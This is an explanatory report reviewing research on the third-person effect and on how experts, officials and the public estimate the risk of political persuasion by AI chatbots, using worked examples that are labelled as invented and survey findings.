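# Does the third-person effect distort expert and policymaker estimates of AI persuasion risk?

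## What the third-person effect is and what would show that it distorts risk estimates

The third-person effect is the tendency of people to believe that media influence others more than themselves, together with the actions that this belief prompts. Researchers have found the belief in studies of advertising, television violence, rap lyrics and political campaigns. A newer case is persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can argue a political position in conversation, and scholars, governments and industry leaders have warned that someone could use such systems to move public opinion on a large scale. These warnings rest partly on a judgment about how easily other people change their minds, and the third-person effect could distort that judgment. If the effect inflates expert estimates, governments and companies may be guarding against a smaller danger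 than they think, but if it does not, people who cite it to discount the warnings are dismissing a danger without examining it.

### Davison's hypothesis

W. Phillips Davison, an American sociologist, named the effect in 1983 in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. *Behavioral Consequences of the Third-Person Effect on Turkish Voters* (İz, 2008) recounts two experiences that prompted his thinking. During the Second World War, the US Army had a service unit of Black soldiers under white officers on the Pacific island of Iwo Jima. Japanese propagandists used leaflets to tell the soldiers that this was not their war and that they should desert. The army withdrew the unit the next day, although nobody had evidence that the leaflets had influenced a single soldier. Davison thought they had influenced the officers, who feared desertions. Later, he asked West German journalists how much newspaper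 editorials influenced the public. Many of them thought that editorials had a considerable effect on ordinary readers but very little on themselves.

Both stories are about people with some power over others, or over what others read, so they are closer to this report's question than a poll of the general public would be. They are weak evidence, though, and Davison added only four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each. He asked about the effects of a theme in a campaign for governor, television advertising to children, the results of early presidential primaries, and the messages of presidential campaigns. In each survey, respondents on average thought others were affected more than they were themselves.

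He also drew on polling from 1945, in a passage that the blog post *The Third Person Effect* reproduces. Nearly four in five Americans said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes toward Jews in the United States, but over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. These answers are in tension because the respondents were one another's "other people". They could both be correct, though, since if a fifth of the public did change, someone who expected some change in others was right.

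The perceptual part of Davison's hypothesis is that members of an audience expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. The behavioural part is that people act on this expectation, so a message can have consequences through people who only anticipate its effect on someone else. Censorship was a leading example, because the censor never admits to being influenced and acts on behalf of people with more impressionable minds.

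The behavioural part of the third-person effect has always had weaker support than the perceptual part. Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun note in *Another Point of View* (2023), a set of essays by scholars of the effect, that Davison illustrated the behavioural part only with anecdotes. In later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, the correlation between perception and behaviour is between .11 and .15, so perception accounts for roughly 1% to 2% of the variation in what people do or say they would do. İz tested both parts on 285 Turkish university students, who read that only two large parties could clear the threshold for entering parliament. The students thought this news would influence others more than themselves, but this belief was not associated with a change in how they intended to vote. Whether *estimates* of AI persuasion are too high is mainly a question about perception.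 A distorted estimate need not distort policy, since a regulator might think the public gullible and still write the same rule she would have written anyway.

### The self-other gap and presumed influence

Researchers usually measure the perceptual part by asking a person how much a message affects others and how much it affects her, then subtracting the second estimate from the first. The difference is the self-other gap.

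Presumed influence is a person's estimate of how much a message affects others, regardless of how much she thinks it affects her. The term comes from *The influence of presumed influence*, in which Gunther and Storey (2003) proposed that people perceive some effect of a message on others and then react to that perception. Someone who believes that a chatbot would sway everybody, herself included, has high presumed influence but no gap between her estimates for others and for herself. Risk estimates are statements of presumed influence, since an official who predicts what AI will do to an election has no reason to mention how it would affect her own vote.

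Davison closed his paper by asking whether people overestimate effects on others or underestimate effects on themselves. A gap between the two estimates cannot show which, as the following invented numbers illustrate. Each number is the percentage chance that a particular message changes someone's mind.

| Her estimate for others | Her estimate for herself | Self-other gap | Truth for others | Truth for her | Her mistake |
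|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | She overrates others |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | She underrates herself |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 | None |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 | She overrates everyone |

Her estimate of the danger to the public is too high in the top and bottom rows, but the bottom row has no gap. So a gap and an inflated risk estimate can each occur without the other.

If people in a representative sample of the public rate themselves, on average, as less persuadable than the average member of the public, some of their estimates must be wrong, because the average person cannot be less persuadable than average. The gap alone doesn't show whether they misjudge themselves, others, or both. Among experts, the same gap could be accurate, since someone who has spent years studying how chatbots persuade people may really be harder to persuade than a randomly chosen voter. Findings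 about the public therefore cannot replace findings about experts.

People also seem to estimate effects on others differently from effects on themselves. *Behind the third-person effect* (McLeod, Detenber and Eveland, 2001) found that people judge effects on others by a rather naive rule that more exposure means more effect, but use a more complex model for themselves, in which the effect depends on conditions. If AI experts reason the same way, which shouldn't be assumed, then news that chatbots have gained another hundred million users would raise their estimates of political persuasion even if most of the new users wanted something unrelated to politics, such as recipes.

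### From one conversation to a population

The table took the true figures as given. In practice researchers have to measure them, and the effect of one conversation is a long way from the effect on a country. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller: a voter must first receive a message and only then can accept it. Most research on AI persuasion, they argue, has looked only at acceptance. Their follow-up survey adds the matter of time. Put together, these considerations suggest a simple product:

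**lasting shift in the population = reach × effect per exposure × persistence**

Reach is the share of the population that receives the message. Effect per exposure is the average change it causes in what those people think or do. Persistence is the fraction of that change that remains on the date that matters, such as election day.

Chen and colleagues supply numbers for each term. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages, a reach of about 0.9%. In a separate experiment with paid survey participants, the same sort of conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points (pp). About 5 pp remained roughly a month later, a persistence of 0.38. Multiplying 0.9%, 13 pp and 0.38 gives about 0.04 pp. Among 130 million American adults, that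 is about 57,000 votes, the figure Chen and colleagues calculate. This calculation rests on the generous assumptions that people who click on an advertisement respond as paid participants do and that support for a policy translates into votes.

The 13-point and 0.04-point figures describe much the same chatbot. A reader who applied the larger figure to the electorate would overestimate the effect by a factor of about 300, even without thinking anyone gullible.

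Each of these terms can vary. Reach was tiny here because an outside campaign had to pay for every conversation. A company that already runs a popular chatbot starts with a large audience, though not necessarily one that wants to discuss politics. The product of these terms also counts only one exposure per person, so repeated conversations, or arguments that users pass on to friends, would need separate terms.

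### What experiments measure

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of randomised study. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign which paid participants see a message or have a conversation, and then question them. Nearly everyone assigned to the message receives it, so the result measures the effect per exposure but not how many people the message would reach outside the study. In a field experiment, researchers randomise people who are using a product or living their lives much as usual, so the result also depends on how many of them the message reaches.

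The kind of persuasion often differs as well. Overt persuasion is a conversation openly devoted to changing a view, while stealth persuasion slips arguments into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both on the same pool of people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One overt conversation in a survey had an effect about ten times larger than eight weeks of stealth persuasion in ordinary use.

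They report the two effects as 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by the SD makes it possible to compare results from different scales, such as a five-point scale of agreement and a hundred-point one. No fixed rate converts SD into percentage points. A small average shift turns opponents into supporters only if they were already close to switching, so the same 0.1 SD may change many people's position on one issue and hardly anyone's on another. An expert who thinks in votes and a researcher who reports in SD can easily misunderstand each other.

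In field experiments, many people never receive the treatment that researchers assign to them. EGAP's methods guide, *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, defines the intent-to-treat effect as the effect of giving someone the opportunity to receive a treatment. It is the average change among everyone assigned, whether or not they were reached. In a field experiment on door-to-door canvassing, 44.6% of the control group voted, compared with slightly under 47% of the people assigned a visit and over 59% of those the canvassers spoke to. It would be misleading to credit canvassing with the gap of more than 14 percentage points between the people reached and the control group, because people who are at home and willing to talk to a canvasser are probably more likely to vote anyway.

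The standard remedy is to divide the intent-to-treat effect by the amount that assignment raised exposure. In the stealth experiment, assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points, so the effect of 0.034 SD among everyone assigned becomes about 0.068 SD per person reached. The division assumes that assignment affected people only through the messages they received. An intent-to-treat effect already accounts for reach, so multiplying it by reach again would understate the danger.

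### What a "yes" would require

To say that the third-person effect distorts expert estimates of AI persuasion risk, in the sense of making them too high, one would need to establish three things:

1. Experts' estimates exceed the effects that researchers have measured.
2. Those experts show a self-other gap.
3. The gap, and not some other error, explains the excess.

Showing that an estimate of risk is too high requires a measurement of the same thing. The estimate and the measurement must share a threat model, meaning an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and how large the harm would be. For example, a foreign government might flood social media with personalised posts, or a company might quietly rewrite its chatbot's instructions. A small effect in a test of the company's method is weak evidence that an expert who had the foreign government in mind overestimated the risk.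 A measurement on this year's systems also doesn't refute a forecast about systems five years from now, or a warning that a large effect is unlikely but possible.

Even when the threat model is clear, someone has to estimate a real-world effect from an experimental result. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large a persuasive video's effect would be as a real advertisement, as a percentage of its effect in the study's survey. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Two people who accept the same experiment could therefore differ sixtyfold in their estimates of the effect on an election.

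Researchers can measure the gap easily by asking experts to estimate, in the same units, how much a specific message would affect the public and how much it would affect them. An expert's alarm about the public is not evidence of a gap, because it leaves out how much she thinks the message would affect her.

Linking the gap between experts' estimates for themselves and for the public to their overestimates is hard, because the two can correlate through arithmetic alone. Suppose a message moves everyone by 2 points, and two experts both estimate that it moves them by 2. One estimates that it moves the public by 6 and the other by 12. Their gaps are 4 and 10, and so are their overestimates. This perfect correlation is not evidence that the third-person effect distorts their estimates, because the gap and the overestimate are both calculated from the estimate for the public. Mike Schmierbach,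 who introduces the essays in *Another Point of View*, raises a related problem in research on censorship. A gap may appear to predict support for restrictions when only the estimate for others predicts it. He adds that the gap may reflect something more general, such as a habit of thinking oneself better than average, which could drive that support by itself.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment that shows a random half of a group of experts good evidence that people like them and the general public respond about equally to persuasive messages, without revealing how strong the response is. If belief in a more gullible public had been inflating the estimates, the experts who saw the evidence should lower their estimates for the public. If they instead raised their estimates for themselves, the gap would close, but the overestimate for the public would remain and would need another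 explanation.

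## Surveys of the self-other gap and whether it is an error

Most of the evidence on the self-other gap comes from students and members of the public rather than from experts. McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017), in *Thinking About the Media*, counted about 200 articles on the gap since 1992. Researchers in countries from Israel to Singapore have found it. They agree much less about whether people who report a gap are mistaken and, if so, whether they misjudge others or themselves.

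### How large the gap is and what changes it

In a 2000 meta-analysis, Paul, Salwen and Dupagne pooled 121 effect sizes from 32 published and unpublished studies and found an overall effect of r = .50. By the usual conversion for two equal groups, the average estimate of media influence on others was about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the average estimate of influence on oneself. This difference is large, but it compares people's opinions about influence and doesn't measure the influence itself.

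Paul, Salwen and Dupagne also examined eight features of the studies that might have affected the size of the gap. Three of them mattered: the sampling method, the type of participant and the message. The gap was larger among college students and in nonrandom samples. Perhaps students think they are smarter than other people. A possibility the meta-analysis calls more disturbing is that the field's reliance on student samples produced the difference.

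Most of this research is about messages that people would be embarrassed to fall for. When people approve of a message, the gap is usually smaller and sometimes reverses. McLeod, Wise and Perryman describe an experiment by Falces, Bautista and Sierra (2011), who varied the quality of the arguments in a health campaign. Participants thought weak arguments would affect others more than themselves, but strong arguments would affect themselves more. It is easier to admit that a good argument changed your mind than that a bad one did. So people might report a smaller gap for a chatbot that argues well from facts than for one they see as a source of propaganda, and a survey question about "AI persuasion" could make them think of either.

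The gap also depends on who the others are. In *Perceived impact of defamation*, Cohen, Mutz and colleagues (1988) gave students a variety of defamatory articles. The students expected the articles to affect others more than themselves, and the difference grew as the others became more distant from them. It also grew when the source had a negative bias, because the students discounted the message themselves but assumed that it would influence others even more. The researchers were interested in libel juries, who have to judge how a defamatory article affected people outside the courtroom. AI regulators are in a similar position, since they also have to estimate an effect on strangers and then act on the estimate.

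People may expect a message to affect distant groups more because they think those groups are weak-minded, or only because they think those groups see more of it. Eveland and colleagues (1999) asked about violent and misogynistic lyrics in rap and death metal, and found that people's estimates of how much a group listened to such music explained a good deal of how strongly they thought it affected that group. Two years later, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found that people applied the same simple rule to others, that more exposure means more effect. They compare this rule to the "magic bullet" model, in which audiences are passive and a message works on everyone it reaches. They connect the contrast between this rule and people's more careful reasoning about themselves to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking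 their circumstances.

Small changes in how people think about comparing themselves with others can alter the gap. In one experiment, the gap narrowed when participants first named ways in which they resembled the average person and widened when they named ways in which they differed (Shen and colleagues, 2015; also described by McLeod, Wise and Perryman). Telling people about the bias seems to help less. David, Liu and Myser (2004) told participants about the self-serving roots of the gap, and it persisted.

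### Comparing perceived effects with actual ones

Sometimes two groups give contradictory answers, so at least one group must be wrong. Jang and Kim (2018) surveyed 1,299 Americans in *Third person effects of fake news*. *People view their political opponents as being more influenced by fake news* (Dolan, 2018) reports that Republicans thought fake news influenced Democratic voters more than Republican ones, while Democrats thought the opposite. Journalists have also contradicted each other. In a content analysis by Muller (2013), German newspapers portrayed American media as having more impact on elections than German media, and American newspapers did the reverse.

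Contradictions like these show that someone is wrong, but not by how much. To measure the error, researchers have to compare people's estimates with the actual effect. McLeod, Wise and Perryman's review summarises the early attempts, which disagree with one another. Gunther (1991) found that people overestimated effects on others, while Gunther and Thorson (1992) found that they overestimated effects on both others and themselves. According to the review, Cohen and colleagues found that people overestimated effects on others and underestimated effects on themselves, though Patrick Meirick, in *Another Point of View*, cites the same experiment only for underestimating effects on the self. The review also lists a finding that the self-other gap came from people underestimating effects on themselves. It attributes some of the disagreement to the different kinds of message the studies used.

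Chung, Heo and Moon (2018), in *Perceived Versus Actual Polling Effects*, made the comparison more directly. They showed 308 people the result of an election poll and had them rate the candidates before and after seeing it. They also asked them how much they thought their own ratings and other people's had changed. People both underestimated the change in their own ratings and overestimated the change in other people's.

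The poll moved some people towards the candidate who was ahead and others towards the one who was behind. Meirick points out that each group thought others had moved further in its own direction than it had, when in fact they had moved less. Part of this follows from how the researchers sorted people. People picked out for having moved towards the leader will, on average, have moved further that way than a sample that includes people who stayed put or went the other way. Random variation in the ratings adds to the problem. A woman who gives a candidate 6 out of 10 and later gives him 7, without having changed her mind, counts as someone the poll changed, even though she would be right to say it had no effect on her.

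Meirick interprets these results as a false consensus effect, in which people assume others react as they do. This would lower some expert estimates. For example, an AI researcher who has argued with chatbots for years and never changed her mind might expect them to have little effect on other people.

Heo, Moon and colleagues followed up with two panels totalling 1,001 people in *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025). Participants underestimated a poll's effect on themselves when it weakened an attitude they already held, but not when it reinforced one. People seem reluctant to admit that a poll weakened their views, which is a narrower failing than not noticing influence in general.

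Heo and colleagues also warn that opposite movements cancel out in the average. Suppose a message wins 20 people in every 100 over to a candidate and drives 18 away from her. It has changed 38 minds, but her support has risen by only 2 points. It is true both that the message influenced many people and that it barely affected the race, and respondents asked how much "influence" it has must choose between these meanings. The net change of 2 points is the right figure for an election forecast, but a researcher who compares it with a respondent's estimate of how many minds changed will wrongly conclude that the respondent exaggerated.

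More of the studies cited here find that people overestimate effects on others than find that they judge those effects correctly, while errors about effects on oneself go in both directions. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that people overestimate how easily others are persuaded. But these studies used messages such as newspaper articles, advertisements and polls, so we cannot assume the error is the same size for conversations with a chatbot.

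### Earned confidence

People who think they are harder to sway than most may be right. *Why we should rethink the third-person effect* (Lyons, 2022) used three nationally representative surveys, covering 10,004 Americans in all, to compare how susceptible to false news people thought they were with behavioural measures of how susceptible they actually were. Americans consistently showed a self-other gap, but between 62% and 68% of those who showed it really were less susceptible than average, and Lyons suggests that some of their confidence may be justified. Yu Tian and Lars Willnat found a similar result in a 2023 survey of 1,014 American adults. Dolan (2025) reports in *News finds me* that nearly 40% of the respondents who thought themselves better than others at recognising fake news were worse at it than average, which means that about 60% were not.

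Whether 62% to 68% is impressive depends on whether "average" means the median or the mean. About half of any randomly chosen group will beat the median, so the people with a gap did 12 to 18 points better than chance by that standard. The mean can be much easier to beat. Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, tracked which websites some of their participants visited. In the period after one survey, about 93% visited no false news site, but a few people made enough visits to bring the mean to 0.43, so almost everyone in that group could truthfully have said that they visited such sites less than average.

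A large majority of respondents saying they are less influenced than others is therefore weaker evidence of error than it seems. In *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects*, Tiedge and colleagues (1991) report that almost 90% of respondents in two Midwestern cities thought the mass media influenced them less than others. Most of those respondents could be correct if the media strongly influence a small minority and have little effect on everyone else.

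Ranks avoid this problem because only half of a population can be in its top half. In the 2021 study, participants judged a set of news headlines and then ranked their ability to recognise made-up news against that of other Americans, from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest). On average they placed themselves at the 69th percentile, and fewer than 12% placed themselves below the 50th. About 73% ranked themselves higher than their performance warranted. The average participant's self-ranking was about 22 percentiles too high, and one in five participants ranked themselves at least 50 percentiles too high.

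Lyons wants researchers to replace the gap with a measure of overconfidence that takes performance into account. The 2021 study's method shows how this works. Suppose a participant rates the accuracy of eight headlines from mainstream outlets and four false ones on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Her average rating is 3.00 for the mainstream headlines and 1.75 for the false ones, so her score for telling them apart is the difference, 1.25. That score was at the 75th percentile in the survey of October and November 2018. She then rates her general ability at 85 and her performance in the study at 75. These self-ratings average 80, so she is overconfident by 5 percentiles.

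Ben gives the mainstream headlines an average rating of 2.63 and the false ones 2.25. The difference, 0.38, is his score, and it puts him at the 25th percentile. He rates himself at the 80th percentile, so his overconfidence is 55 points. The table adds two more invented people and approximates the self-other gap as the distance between a self-rating and the 50th percentile.

| Participant | Self-rating | Measured percentile | Gap (self-rating minus 50) | Overconfidence (self-rating minus measured) |
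|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 75 | 30 | 5 |
| Ben | 80 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Carla | 60 | 75 | 10 | −15 |
| Dan | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Ana and Ben have the same gap, but Ana is nearly right and Ben is badly wrong. Dan has no gap, yet he is further from the truth than Ana. Carla thinks she is better than most people but underestimates how much better she is. Three in four Americans can be overconfident even though most of those with a gap are less susceptible than average, because people like Ana can be right that they beat the average but overestimate by how much.

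The corrected measure has a weakness too, because differences in overconfidence between people come more from how well they judged the headlines than from how highly they rated themselves. Percentile ranks for actual performance run evenly from 1 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29, while the self-ratings in the 2021 study had a standard deviation of about 18. When Lyons and colleagues separated the two, actual ability was the stronger predictor of outcomes such as visiting false news sites, though they suspect this is partly because they measured self-ratings less precisely.

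The same problem affects their finding about the worst performers. On average, people in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 63rd or 64th percentile, and people in the top quarter put themselves at the 74th. The least able people seem to be the least aware of their lack of ability, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Critics reply that if nearly everyone's self-rating is close to the 69th percentile, the people with the lowest scores will appear the most overconfident, however much insight they have into their own ability.

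Percentiles are hard to apply to estimates of AI persuasion mainly because they are relative. Someone who belongs at the 47th percentile but places himself at the 69th may have overrated his own skill or underrated everyone else's. If he only overrated himself, he could still be right about how often false news fools other people. So the finding that Americans place themselves 22 percentiles too high does not show that they overestimate the danger to the public.

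### People who may really be harder to fool

AI researchers' confidence might be justified, as it was for many of Lyons's respondents. He found that traits associated with a larger gap, such as involvement in the subject, tended not to be associated with actual overconfidence. In the 2021 study, people with more political knowledge were less overconfident. Both results suggest that using the gap to measure experts' bias would mistake some real resistance for bias.

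Other studies of well-informed people are less reassuring. In the survey by Tiedge and colleagues, respondents with more education had a larger gap, mainly because they gave higher estimates of the media's influence on others. Those are the estimates that matter for risk, though the higher ones might be correct.

Professional expertise does not consistently affect the self-other gap. McLeod, Wise and Perryman cite a survey about prescription drug advertisements (Huh and Langteau, 2007) in which doctors had a smaller gap than the general public, but consumer experts had a larger one. One possible reason is that doctors talk to patients who have seen the advertisements, while consumer experts spend more time on how advertising works. If so, AI researchers who watch ordinary people use chatbots might have a smaller gap than those who mainly study what the systems can do.

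The self-other gap may depend more on whether people think they are experts than on whether they are. Lasorsa (1989) studied reactions to *Amerika*, a television series inspired by the Cold War. People who considered themselves politically expert had a larger gap, but people who scored higher on an objective measure of political knowledge did not. Rauch (2010) interviewed activists, who said that their specialised knowledge and alternative sources of information helped them resist the harmful effects of mainstream news. They may have been right, but people who overestimate their own resistance would say the same thing.

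Richard Perloff and Lijiang Shen, whose 2023 essay prompted *Another Point of View*, discuss a way to divide a self-other gap into an accurate part and a distorted part when researchers know how a message affects the person's subgroup. Suppose an AI researcher thinks a chatbot's argument would change the minds of 10% of the public and 4% of AI researchers, and gives herself a 2% chance of changing hers. Her gap is 8 points. If measurement confirms the 6-point difference between the public and her colleagues, then 6 of the 8 points are accurate and 2 are distorted. Without the measurement, her belief about her colleagues is as open to question as her belief about herself. If the true figures were 7% for the public, 1% for AI researchers and 1% for her, the 6-point difference would be accurate, but she would have overestimated the effect on both groups.

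Being hard to fool is also different from being hard to persuade. The studies by Lyons and his colleagues are about false news, and an expert who is good at spotting false claims may have no special defence against a chatbot that persuades by selecting true ones. Her skill at judging headlines might therefore justify some confidence that she can resist misinformation, but much less that she can resist AI persuasion in general.

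### From the gap to support for restrictions

Even where a gap is an error, it may have little effect on policy. Its correlation with behaviour is small, and Lyons and Sun argue in *Another Point of View* that no study has established that the gap causes the behaviour. People interested in politics may have a larger gap because they really are harder to mislead, and may also be more willing to act against misleading content, so the gap and the action would correlate without either causing the other. Favouring a restriction could also lead people to see others as vulnerable. Julie Andsager adds that researchers often asked about hypothetical actions, such as contacting a political representative. She suspects that many apparent confirmations arose because people gave the answer that seemed proper or because the survey suggested the idea to them.

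Another flaw is that most researchers use the gap to predict support for censorship. On a seven-point scale, a person who rates the effect on others at 3 and on herself at 1 has the same gap as one who rates them at 7 and 5, though the second thinks the message is far more powerful. Some researchers therefore use the "diamond model", which includes both the difference between the two estimates and their sum, a measure of how powerful a person thinks the message is overall.

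But the diamond model cannot show that the gap matters either. Suppose that support for a ban depends only on the estimate for others:

**support = 0.4 × others**

The estimate for others equals half the difference plus half the sum, so the same relationship can take this form:

**support = 0.2 × (others − self) + 0.2 × (others + self)**

A researcher who fits the second equation finds a positive coefficient for the gap, even though people's estimates for themselves make no difference to their support. Mike Schmierbach, citing Chung and Moon (2016), notes that the two equations are arithmetic transformations of each other and fit the data equally well. He recommends testing whether the estimate for others matters more when the estimate for oneself is low. If it does, that is some evidence that people compare themselves with others when deciding what to restrict.

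The results vary by subject. McLeod, Wise and Perryman list studies in which a larger gap was associated with support for censoring pornography, television violence and rap lyrics. But Gunther (1991), who studied a defamatory news story, found no link between the gap and support for punitive damages against the newspaper. Paradise and Sullivan (2012) found no link between the perceived negative effects of Facebook and support for regulating it. Wei and Lo (2007) found that support for restricting political attack advertisements was associated with perceived effects on others but not with the gap.

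Fake news is probably the closest of these subjects to AI persuasion, and the usual prediction failed there. In Jang and Kim's survey, people with a larger gap were more likely to support teaching media literacy and less likely to support regulation. Dolan reports Jang's explanation that people may not want the government to limit their own freedom of speech because others are vulnerable. If the problem lies with other people, educating them seems more reasonable than regulating everyone.

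People who believe a message affects them too have a different reason to want protection than people who believe it affects only others. *Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views* covers four national surveys from 2021, in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Mexico. Presumed influence on oneself and on others both predicted support for regulating platforms, but their roles differed with the form of regulation, which subtracting one from the other would have hidden.

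Support for restrictions may depend more on a general attitude than on estimates of effects on others or oneself. McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found that paternalism was the strongest predictor of support for censorship, whether they modelled perceived effects on others or on oneself. A paternalistic official might favour a strict rule on persuasive chatbots even after accepting evidence that the chatbots persuade few people. The self-other gap may have more to do with how dangerous people think a technology is than with what they want done about it. In surveys of the British and American public by Altay and Acerbi (2023), the belief that others are more vulnerable was the strongest predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation.

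## Surveys of how the public, experts and officials rate the danger

Most surveys of the public, politicians and experts ask how worried people are or whether they agree with a general statement, rather than how much harm they expect. Only an estimate of the amount of harm can turn out to be too high by a measurable amount. Two officials might both strongly agree that AI threatens elections, even though one expects chatbots to move 50,000 votes in a national election and the other expects 5 million. The survey would record the same answer for both, and no experiment could show that either answer was an exaggeration. These surveys are therefore better evidence of how alarmed people are than of how accurately they judge the danger.

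### Worry about misinformation

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, looked for attitudes associated with worry about misinformation. In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, they recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom and 302 in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They asked how big a problem made-up news is in the participant's country, whether false or misleading news is a problem for democracy, and how much of a threat "fake news" is to society. The answers measure how concerned participants were, not how large an effect they thought false news has. Someone who thinks false news rarely changes a vote could still call it a very serious threat, perhaps because they expect close elections.

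Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they and others could identify false or misleading news. British participants gave themselves 5.14 on average, their friends and family 4.18, and people in general 3.47. The American averages were 5.13, 4.17 and 3.27. Altay and Acerbi calculated the gap between self and others by subtracting the average of the two ratings for others from the self-rating. The gap comes to about 1.3 points in the United Kingdom and 1.4 in the United States. Overall, 77% of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were, and 18% thought the reverse.

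The gap was the strongest of the five possible predictors of worry that Altay and Acerbi compared:

| Predictor | Correlation with worry, UK | Correlation with worry, US |
|---|---|---|
| Self-other gap | .28 | .30 |
| Negative attitude to new technologies | .16 | .01 |
| Belief that social problems have clear causes and simple solutions | .13 | .14 |
| Belief that the world is dangerous | .17 | .10 |
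| Belief that everyone, oneself included, has difficulty spotting misinformation | .14 | .14 |

Together, the five predictors accounted for about 10% of the variation in worry in each country, leaving most of the differences between people unexplained. The 10% doesn't measure how much the gap contributes to the average level of worry. If everyone underrated other people's ability by the same amount, that error might raise everyone's worry but would explain none of the differences between them.

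Altay and Acerbi also examined separately the two parts of the gap, confidence in oneself and confidence in others. Low confidence in people in general correlated with worry at .26 in the United Kingdom and .30 in the United States, while low confidence in friends and family had no significant correlation in either country. In the United States, then, people's opinion of others in general predicted their worry as well as the gap did. High confidence in one's own ability also went with more worry, though less strongly (.14 and .16). The belief that everyone has difficulty was probably such a weak predictor because it combines doubt about others, which went with more worry, and doubt about oneself, which went with less.

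These correlations do not show what causes what. A low opinion of other people's judgment may make someone worry about misinformation, but someone who has read many alarming stories about it may also conclude that other people are gullible.

Altay and Acerbi caution that the gap is not necessarily a bias since, as Lyons found, some people who consider themselves less vulnerable are right. They do suspect that their participants were too pessimistic about others, because people are good at identifying fake news in surveys, most people largely avoid the sources that publish it, and even young children can reject information from incompetent or malevolent sources. These are reasonable grounds for thinking better of the public, but they don't show how far off the participants were. Their average answer about people in general was between "slightly disagree" and "neither agree nor disagree", and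 nobody knows which answer would have been correct.

In a second pair of surveys, with 300 British and 299 American participants, Altay and Acerbi showed people alarming headlines about misinformation from prominent news outlets. The more worried participants were more willing to like and share the headlines. If people do what they say they would, the most worried members of the public pass on the most warnings, and officials and journalists who use social media will see more alarm than the average person feels. But Altay and Acerbi note that very few people who say they would share a headline do so when they get the chance.

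People's concern about misinformation also seems to be a poor guide to how much of it there is. Altay and Acerbi cite a cross-country comparison by Knuutila and colleagues (2022), in which fear of misinformation was unrelated to its prevalence.

Concern about AI in particular was widespread by August 2023. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 American adults that month on how concerned they were that AI could be used to spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election. About 45% were very concerned, 39% were somewhat concerned, and fewer than 10% were not concerned at all. The question was about possible use, and AI almost certainly could be used this way. A respondent could therefore be very concerned, and right that such misinformation would appear, even if it persuaded nobody.

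People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about as likely to be concerned as everyone else, though Yan and colleagues had expected them to be less concerned. News about AI was a better predictor. Each step up a seven-step scale of how often people came across it went with 28% higher odds of concern. People who got their AI news from television had 47% higher odds than people who did not, and the difference was largest among those aged 65 and over. The survey cannot show that news coverage caused the concern, since worried people may pay more attention to it.

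The data on technical workers do not show that experts, who know AI first-hand, are free of television's effect on viewers. People in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had 1.63 times other people's odds of being concerned, but they were under 10% of the sample, and the uncertainty around this figure ran from slightly lower odds to more than three times as high.

### Whether knowing about AI widens the gap

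Recent studies of AI-generated misinformation suggest that people feel less immune to it than to older media. Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, collected 726 questionnaires and found that respondents recognised that they, too, were easily influenced. Those who perceived stronger effects on themselves and on others were more inclined to take corrective action, but not restrictive action. In *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a three-country study, participants also admitted that they were susceptible to AI-generated content, though they still saw others as more vulnerable.

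Both studies are about perceived influence, so neither provides an estimate that an experiment could check. Someone who decides that AI can fool even her may also become more alarmed as the gap between her ratings of its influence on others and on herself shrinks, so a small gap doesn't show that people are unworried.

The evidence most relevant to experts comes from Taiwan. Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, showed 497 adults a false health message in the style of LINE, a messaging app. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages, and the researchers adapted others from false messages already in circulation. Participants rated how much the message would influence them and how much it would influence the general public.

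People with higher AI literacy had a larger gap. The standardised coefficient was .22, meaning that among people who were alike on the other measures, those one standard deviation higher in AI literacy had a gap 0.22 standard deviations larger on average. The gap was also larger among people who were more inclined to think critically or more confident that they could verify information. It was smaller among people who reported more mental effort in judging the message (coefficient −.30), perhaps because those who struggled could see that they might be fooled.

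AI researchers presumably score very high on AI literacy, so the simplest extrapolation is that they have a larger gap than the public. If the relationship holds that far out, a hypothetical researcher two standard deviations above average in AI literacy should have a gap about 0.44 standard deviations larger than average. But she may also know how hard it is to judge AI-generated text. If that puts her one standard deviation above average in the effort she reports, her predicted gap falls by 0.30, to 0.14 above average. Whether researchers should have a larger or smaller gap than the public depends on which effect is greater. The Taiwanese survey can't settle this for AI researchers, because Chen and Chiu recruited their participants through university courses, social media advertisements and community organisations.

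Participants rated their own understanding and skills on the literacy scale, so the result may reflect confidence more than knowledge. This would fit Lasorsa's older finding about people who considered themselves politically expert.

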